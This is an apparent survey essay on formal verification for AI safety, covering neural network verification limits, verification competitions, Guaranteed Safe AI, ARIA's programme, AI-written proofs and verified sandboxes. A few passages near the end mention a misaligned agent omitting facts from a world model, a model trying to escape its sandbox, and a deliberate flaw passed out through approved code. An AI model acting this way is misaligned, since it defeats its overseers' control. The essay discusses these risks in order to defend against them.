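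Guarantees for certificates and shields come closest to safety, but they also depend on the most assumptions about the world. Guarantees about a network alone need fewer assumptions but cover less. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) describes this limit in provable repair, which constrains a network's outputs directly. A robot must often avoid collisions, and whether it does depends on what happens after the network produces its output.

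### Why a proved property can fail in use

Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. With 53 binary digits, a common format, a computer can get

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The first line goes wrong because 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 binary digits, so the computer rounds the 1 away. Processors that do many additions in parallel may change the order of the additions from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

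Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still fail to bound the deployed network's output. They also built networks that behaved normally in exact arithmetic but misbehaved in a particular deployment environment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A more precise verifier would not have helped, because the deployed network computes something different from the network the verifier analyses.

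Szász and colleagues designed these networks to mislead verifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary ones. But Cordeiro and colleagues cite earlier work that found floating-point counterexamples to properties proved for exact arithmetic. The risk is greatest when a property only just holds. The smallest repair of the braking network gives a force of exactly 0.5 at x = 0.3, so a downward rounding error would break the rule. An engineer could require 0.51 instead, though a margin like this wouldn't stop a deliberate backdoor.

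Networks that use whole numbers avoid part of the problem, because the order of additions doesn't change the result as long as the numbers stay within range. Four of the 46 studies in the review concern networks with such reduced-precision arithmetic. Other work, such as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), deals with floating-point numbers directly.

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output missed its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still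 got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof. They concede that the verdict on such a borderline case could still differ on another machine.

A second gap is that ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, a central operation in image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. For other operations, the documentation refers readers to software libraries. A verifier and a car's software could both follow this documentation and still compute different results, though it is unclear whether this has ever led to a false proof.

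Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0, the new language for properties, lists the minimum that any model format has to define, so the meaning of a property no longer depends on a particular version of ONNX. ONNX still needs a precise definition, and a working group has started on a version for safety-related systems.

The environment can also differ from its model. One study in the review verified a simplified model of a network for adaptive cruise control, and Newcomb and Ochoa warn that the model may leave out some of the real system's behaviour. In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, the real car once came much closer to the pedestrian than the simulated one had, so a proof about the simulated distance would not have held for the real car.

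Another reviewed study allows for such differences. It simulates many runs, measures how close the worst ones come to breaking a rule, and then reduces that margin using a known limit on how far real runs can stray from simulated ones. Suppose that 95% of simulated runs stay at least 3 metres from any obstacle, and that no real run strays more than 1 metre from its simulated version. Then at least 95% of real runs stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle. Engineers still need evidence from the real system that the 1 metre limit holds.

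### What studies rarely measure

The evidence about accidents comes mainly from simulations, in which shields prevented many collisions, and from a few runs on a test track. Measuring accidents in ordinary use is hard because they are rare. If a system runs for n hours without an accident, we can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that a system has fewer than one accident per million hours therefore takes about three million accident-free hours. Comparing a system with and without a shield could take even longer. The need for so much testing is a good reason to want proofs, but it also makes it hard to check whether the proofs reduce accidents.

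There is also little evidence about cost. Newcomb and Ochoa asked how formal methods improve on testing and found material for an answer in 18 of the 46 papers. That material is mostly argument, such as that tests can't cover infinitely many inputs or prove that no failure exists. Both points are true, but they don't show that a verifier finds more of the dangerous faults than a test team with the same budget. A direct comparison would give a formal methods team and a testing team equal time and money, then count the serious faults that each finds and fixes.

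Repair papers more often compare their method with a simpler one, such as fine-tuning or random changes. *RepTran* (2026) presents a method that searches for repairs to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In all 18 test cases, the method had a higher repair rate than Arachne, an earlier method, and random baselines, with a maximum of 95.2%. But it also broke more correct behaviour than the random baselines.

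Studies also seldom examine how guarantees combine. Suppose a camera network misses an obstacle 1% of the time and a backup sensor misses it 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it 0.1% of the time. If the backup always fails when the camera network does, perhaps because both struggle in fog, both miss it 1% of the time. Testing the two components separately can't show whether their failures are independent.

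Proofs combine only if one proof establishes what the next one assumes. The safety proof for a car's shield assumes that the measured distance is right. A robustness proof for the camera network doesn't establish that, so the two proofs together don't show that the car is safe. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that most verification covers individual models, although a system can also fail because of one weak component or the interactions between components.

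One study in the review did analyse several parts together, in an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses a neural network. A monitor evaluates the proposed flight plan, and a separate component switches to a backup plan when necessary. The researchers generated the switching component's code from a formal specification, with a proof at each step, and used a solver to check the monitor's design against safety properties. This approach requires the monitor to recognise a bad plan and the backup to be safe, but it doesn't require a proof that the network always chooses well.

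### What competitions can show

Verification has better comparative evidence than most of the other methods because of its annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run all the tools themselves on computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. Eight teams took part in 2025 and eleven in 2026.

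The scoring strongly discourages wrong answers. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. On one set of problems in 2026, the tool SobolBox got 19 of 21 right and the other two wrong. Its total was 190 − 300 = −110, so it scored zero for the set.

Some problems test the verifiers themselves. One set consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks, so the organisers know which properties hold. Another contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding. A longer-term goal is to require every tool to supply a proof that a simpler program can check. The verifier Marabou can already produce such proofs, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that its built-in checker uses floating-point numbers and that an exact checker is slower.

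The results show how well verifiers solve the competition's problems, but not how much the solutions matter for safety. In one set of problems, verifiers must check whether a classifier for indoor robots keeps the right label when the camera moves, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A moving robot's camera would shake far more than that. Participants also propose many of the problems and vote on which count towards the main ranking. The winning tool's developers proposed, alone or with others, seven of the 23 sets that the 2026 report describes. They removed most of the cases with counterexamples from one of these sets, and acknowledge that the set may therefore fail to expose wrong proofs.

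The reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, compares tools that build controllers from specifications. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2015) describes the first edition, in which five tools built controllers for finite-state systems with safety rules. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016) describes a new track for full linear temporal logic. *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2018 the organisers ranked tools by both the number and the quality of their solutions.

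Shield synthesis solves games similar to those in SYNTCOMP, so progress in the competition could lead to better tools for building shields. But the competition starts from a finished specification and does not involve learned models, so it can't show whether a shield's model of the road is accurate or how much reward a learning agent loses because of the shield.

Repair researchers have borrowed problems from VNN-COMP, but these don't include the data needed to measure how much accuracy a repaired network loses. A repair competition could keep VNN-COMP's equal hardware and heavy penalties, and add hidden tests for side effects. Specification benchmarks such as *Verus-SpecGym* rely on agreed answers, which don't exist for a pedestrian detector. Newcomb and Ochoa call for common datasets, network designs and measures so that researchers can compare tools fairly.

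### What safety engineers would ask for

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out what such evidence should look like. It distinguishes evaluating a model from evaluating a whole system where people will use it, and describes the second as largely undeveloped for systems with learned components. It calls for benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a failure would cause in each. Engineers would then calculate risk as the probability of failure times the harm it would cause, and keep that risk below a limit throughout a range of possible conditions.

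For example, suppose a car's braking system has these failure rates:

| Road | Chance of failure per trip | Harm from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1% | 1 |
| Icy | 5% | 10 |

If 10% of trips are on ice, the average risk per trip is

0.9 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.059

If 30% are on ice, it rises to 0.157. With a limit of 0.1, the same car is acceptable in the first climate but not in the second. A robustness proof for the camera doesn't provide any of the numbers in this calculation, but a probabilistic shield can put an upper bound on the chance of failure if its model of the road is right.

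The National Academies also distinguish between reliable systems, which work under expected conditions, robust systems, which cope with modest changes, and resilient systems, which can recover from the unexpected. They find that machine learning researchers have concentrated on reliability, recently turned to robustness, and largely neglected resilience. Verification and certified training mostly address robustness, and usually only to small changes in the input. The National Academies point out that changes in the weather matter more in most applications but are hard to describe as simple changes to pixels. They suggest using generative models to produce such changes and then verifying the network against them. VNN-COMP includes a set of problems of this kind, but it only tests changes in the slant of handwritten digits.

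They also want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after an accident. Formal methods suit this demand because they can produce evidence before anyone uses the system. However, the National Academies note that most safety standards and regulations also require testing and recertification after a change. A repair that takes a minute to compute could therefore require recertification, and published repair times don't include the time that would take.

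## Can any of this reach general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, has no single task. It may write a program for one person and help another plan a drug trial. Most of the methods so far need a component with a known task and a network small enough to analyse. Even the small language models that ProGrad edited are several times larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition. A faster verifier would still need a specification, and nobody can write one for everything people might ask such a model to do.

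Researchers who want proofs about general-purpose AI therefore mostly try to prove properties of something other than the model. Some would check the model's outputs before anyone acts on them. Others would replace the model with ordinary code, or secure the software and hardware around it.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious proposal is "Guaranteed Safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Seshia, whose verified AI programme had raised many of the same problems in 2016. Their approach has three parts:

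- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The proof may put a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

Suppose an AI designs a controller for part of a power grid. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz all day with at least 99.9% probability. The world model would describe how generators, demand and weather affect the frequency, and the verifier would check a proof that the controller meets the requirement in that model.

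Formal verification has always used this arrangement of a system, an environment and a property, but here the environment has to include much more. The braking network's environment was a range of distances and a sensor, while the environment of an AI that acts in many parts of society could include markets, human bodies and the reactions of millions of people.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches that differ in how strong each part is. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a model that experts have audited, or one that follows from the laws of physics.

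The AI itself does not need to be verified. In the version that Dalrymple took to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the AI proposes a controller and a certificate, and a "gatekeeper" allows the controller to run on the grid only if the certificate is valid. On small problems, language models already propose barrier certificates that are checked in this way. While the controller runs, a monitor compares the grid with the world model and switches to a backup controller if the two diverge.

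### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The argument for a guarantee about the real world needs five premises:

1. The world model is accurate, or its errors stay within known limits.
2. The specification rules out the harms that matter.
3. The verifier can prove that the AI's output meets the specification in the world model.
4. The real system starts in a state that the proof covers and runs as the model describes.
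5. Developers and users send the AI's important outputs through the check.

If all five hold, the risk of harm is no higher than the proof allows. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), mainly disputes the first and fourth. He argues that a proof concerns symbols, so it is only as good as the model that connects them to the world. Nobody has an adequate model for many of the threats people worry about most, such as engineered pathogens. A proof that a new molecule is harmless would need a model of the human body that biologists can't supply.

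A small calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose that the proof limits the risk of failure to 0.1% if the world model is right, but that there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. If a wrong model gives no protection at all, the total risk can be as high as

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021

or 2.1%. A proof that cut the first figure to 0.01% would lower the total only to 2.0%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model, and the 2% is a human judgment that no verifier can check.

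Defenders reply that a world model can allow a range of behaviours, all covered by the proof, so it doesn't have to predict everything. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of ARIA's plans, Ammann asks for models that can express uncertainty even where nobody can assign probabilities. She also proposes specifications that compare an action with doing nothing. A planner for a hospital would then have to show that its plan adds little risk, which is easier than showing that no patient will come to harm.

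The problem with this reply is that a model that allows every behaviour is useless for a proof, as with the rush-hour traffic that Seshia and colleagues described. The model must therefore exclude some behaviours, and someone has to justify excluding them. Such a justification is feasible for a generator whose manufacturer has measured its limits. It is much harder for the readers of a chatbot's answers, because what they do next depends on who they are and what else they know.

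Dickson's other main objection is that even with perfect equations, a proof about a physical system depends on measurements of its starting state. If errors double every second, a 1-millimetre error in the starting position grows to about 1 metre after ten seconds.

Control engineers have a good answer to this when a system has feedback, meaning it can keep measuring and correcting itself. A barrier certificate covers a whole region of starting states, so nobody has to know the exact one. If a controller halves errors every second, an error of 1 metre shrinks to about 1 millimetre in ten seconds. This approach doesn't work for an AI-designed microbe that someone has released, because nobody can steer it back to the laboratory.

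The third premise is also far from settled. Ammann accepts that it may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable, and hopes that AI can find neural certificates for such systems instead. Li and colleagues could not get such a direct proof even for a drone with 12 state variables, and a national grid has many more.

Dickson's objections therefore seem much stronger against a guarantee for AI in general than against guarantees for engineered systems. Engineers have equations, sensors and backup controllers for grids, pumps and aircraft. Guaranteed Safe AI could let people use a powerful AI to design parts of such systems. It offers much less when the AI gives advice, writes to the public or does biological research, which are a large part of what makes a model general-purpose.

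### Replacing the model with proved code

In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI should run only as code with a proof that it meets human requirements, on hardware that won't run anything else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They reason that even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible.

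Neural networks would still do the learning. The plan is roughly as follows:

1. Train a network to do a task.
2. Use AI tools to work out which algorithm the network has learned.
3. Rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code.
4. Have an AI prove that the code meets its specification, and check the proof with a small, trusted program.

People would then need to trust the checker, the specification and the hardware, but not need to understand or trust the network or the AI that wrote the proof.

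The second step, extracting a program from the trained network, is the weakest. Tegmark's group later tested it with MIPS, which succeeded on only about half of a set of simple tasks, all using small recurrent networks. No one has extracted a program that does what a large language model does, and there may be none short enough to analyse. Extracted code with billions of unexplained constants would be as opaque as the original model.

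AI coding offers a way to skip the extraction. Each job still needs a specification, but given one, a general-purpose model can write a new program and a proof that the program meets it. The program can then run without the model. This replaces opaque computation with proved code wherever a program can do the work, though it doesn't produce a provable AGI.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024. It originally had three strands. One would build tools for modelling and proof, another would train AI systems to use them, and the last would apply the results to physical systems such as supply chains.

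ARIA cancelled most of the training strand in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably not have chosen any of the teams. The leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

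The programme then cancelled its next funding round for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity, but it let existing projects finish. One project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is testing its tools with companies.

The reasons for the change bear on the fifth premise. The programme originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, now considers timely international agreement less likely. ARIA also says that events have refuted its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper at one company doesn't protect against an attacker who uses a capable model without one. The programme now aims to make society's important systems harder to attack, whatever AI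 the attacker has.

In late 2026 the tools strand is fully funded, and eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its tools should let engineers combine different kinds of mathematical model, let many AI agents work on proofs in parallel, and help people review the agents' specifications.

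Ammann herself raises some doubts about the plan. It assumes that AI agents can help without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She asks whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof from a misaligned agent, but it can't detect that the agent left an inconvenient fact out of the world model.

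### What cheap proofs change

The programme's reliance on AI-written proofs has held up well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines in the language Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents generated about six billion output tokens, and humans guided the mathematics only through occasional short instructions.

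Software rarely has a specification as clear as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and which mathematicians have agreed on for centuries. A program also confirmed that the statement Claude proved is the same one that appears in Lean's main library.

A project that Anthropic carried out with the company Theorem got around this by choosing a property that suits almost any program. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), they report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test already contains a simple specification, namely that the program should not crash, and a proof extends it from the inputs that someone tried to all of them:

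for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on x

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), "normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, whose small core program checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries.

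The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or more than 30 lines per instruction. Nobody will read proofs this long, but that isn't necessary if the checker and the statement of the property are correct.

Trying to prove that a program never crashes also reveals bugs that make it crash. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs this way that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some programs had to be changed before Claude could prove that they never crash, and it failed to prove this for others.

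The guarantee has several stated limits:

- It covers the chosen entry points, so a library may have bugs elsewhere.
- It applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.
- It covers programs that run in a single thread and include all their code in one file. Bugs from multithreading or from code loaded at run time are outside it.
- It assumes that the hardware works as the model describes.

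A program can also meet this specification and be useless. A decompression library that always returned the wrong file without crashing would pass. OpenNET describes two further results with richer specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language's behavior.

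The proof established only that the new interpreter matched that description. Checking that the description matched Python required testing, so the researchers compared the new interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known special cases.

Other groups have started to extend proofs to more kinds of machines. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86, a processor family harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. His team used leading AI models guided by human experts. Because the proof is about the compiled machine code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

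In all of these examples, a general-purpose model writes proofs about ordinary code, not about itself. Ordinary code has a structure that a proof can follow because a programmer usually had a reason for each step, whereas a network's weights come with no such reasons. AI may still improve network verification indirectly by helping people build better verifiers, but a proof may still have to cover an exponential number of ReLU combinations.

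### When the proof is the easy part

As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the work. Kleppmann (2025) foresaw this shift in *Prediction*. He argued that proofs suit language models because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model tries again, so its mistakes do no harm. The hard part would then be defining what to prove.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (September 2026) respond to a report that Claude had formalised a software kit and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding bugs doesn't show whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck is now specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

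An experiment supports them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break a program's unwritten rules without making it crash. The researchers took 21 such bugs that developers had already fixed in four well-known open-source projects, and had the model Mythos 5 look for them. In one condition they told it which rule the code broke. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, gives the results:

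| Method | Bugs found when told the rule | Bugs found without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof of correctness | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution (solving for inputs that reach a fault) | 13 of 21 | – |
| Fuzzing with checks written by the model | 1 of 21 | – |

With the rule, trying to prove the code correct exposed every bug, but without it the same method missed 13 and did slightly worse than reading the code. The proofs were informal and no program checked them, but a formal proof would have the same problem, because a checker can't supply a missing rule either.

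The bottleneck may be easing for this kind of rule. Without hints, the older model Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, while Mythos 5.2 found 15. The set of bugs is small, and newer models have memorized some of the old ones, which may explain part of the gain. Still, a better model would plausibly be better at inferring what a compression library is supposed to do, since the code, its documentation and similar libraries all contain clues.

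Other specifications are missing because nobody has decided what they should require. People can't work out from the code how much risk a city should accept from a cheaper power grid, or what a medical chatbot may tell a teenager. Ammann treats this as a problem for social science as well as mathematics. ARIA has sought research on how affected people could agree on acceptable risks, and how to combine their preferences when they disagree. A model might help people see the consequences of each option, but if it also picked the option, the proof would show only that the system does what the model chose.

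The assumptions beneath a proof need as much attention as the specification. In *Who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes describes a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Fuzzing it still uncovered a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run, which the proof didn't cover. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology, but hearing that a system is "formally verified" doesn't reassure him because people use the phrase for very different things.

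Verifiers need checking too. The Linux kernel contains one that checks whether small programs in a format called eBPF are safe to run inside the kernel. Anthropic's researchers used Claude's informal proofs to examine it and found more than a hundred ways it broke its own correctness rules. In one case, dating from 2020, it applied a rule about 64-bit pointers to a 32-bit comparison, so it accepted a dangerous program that let a local user gain extra privileges. People trust Rocq's core more than this verifier because it is much smaller and simpler.

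### What Gödel's argument rules out

Some people doubt that any proof about AI safeguards could be complete. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a proof that formalizes this doubt by extending the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents its proof as support for a security model in which people continuously monitor and update AI systems.

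The result counts against installing a fixed set of safeguards and treating the problem as solved, but it doesn't show that proofs about AI systems are useless. Gödel's theorems, known since 1931, limit what one system of axioms can prove in total, yet many particular statements remain provable. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, was proved decades later.

Software offers an even closer parallel. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Claude nevertheless proved that 239 programs always exit normally on inputs below a certain size. This limit means that any general method must sometimes fail or stop without an answer, as verifiers do, but an engineer who needs to prove one property of one braking network often still can.

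Incompleteness arguments also show that gaps exist, but not how common or dangerous they are. A safeguard with one obscure gap and a safeguard that fails every day are both incomplete. People have to attack safeguards and count the failures to tell the two apart, which is another reason for the monitoring that NIST recommends. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI also want run-time monitoring, so the two sides largely agree on this point.

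### Proving the software around the model

The narrower aim is to secure the systems around the model without proving anything about the model itself. These systems include the sandbox where an agent runs, the operating system, the servers that store the model's weights, and the programs that decide which tool calls to allow. They are ordinary software and hardware, so the recent progress applies to them directly.

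They also tend to have specifications that somebody can write. Two examples would be:

- The agent's program can't write to any file outside its own folder.
- No data leaves the machine except through one logged channel.

Neither requires a definition of harm or a theory of the model's goals, and both would hold whether the model was helpful, confused or trying to escape.

Besides the Linux flaw, Anthropic used Claude to find a bug that let any local user of a Mac take control of the whole machine through a helper program for the Finder, which Apple has fixed. An AI agent confined to an ordinary user account could in principle have exploited such a bug, and a rule about its permitted tool calls would not have restrained it once it controlled the computer.

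There is good evidence that components proved correct resist attack. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which software that included the formally verified seL4 microkernel held up under sustained attack by experts. One of the test systems was a helicopter with people on board. At that time, proof effort grew too quickly with system size for most projects to do the same, but AI has started to reduce that effort.

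Interest has moved in the same direction. The newsletter that had covered Guaranteed Safe AI announced that it would focus more directly on AI security (*Can we secure AI with formal methods*, 2025).

Infrastructure for AI is in some respects harder to verify than a compression library. Large models run on many processors at once, and the proofs for the 123 libraries do not cover multithreading. The graphics processors that do most of the calculation would need their own mathematical models. Ammann notes that a regulator or customer also needs good reason to believe that a supplier's proof is about the system in front of them, and her programme treats this as an open problem.

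Even a perfect sandbox controls only the routes by which a model can act, and most useful models need some route to the outside. A coding agent has to hand over code that someone then runs, so a deliberate flaw in the code would leave the sandbox through the approved channel. The developers could require a proof along with the code, which would catch the flaw if it broke the specification. If an agent hands over advice instead, the proved sandbox guarantees only where the advice went, and the people who read it have to judge its quality.
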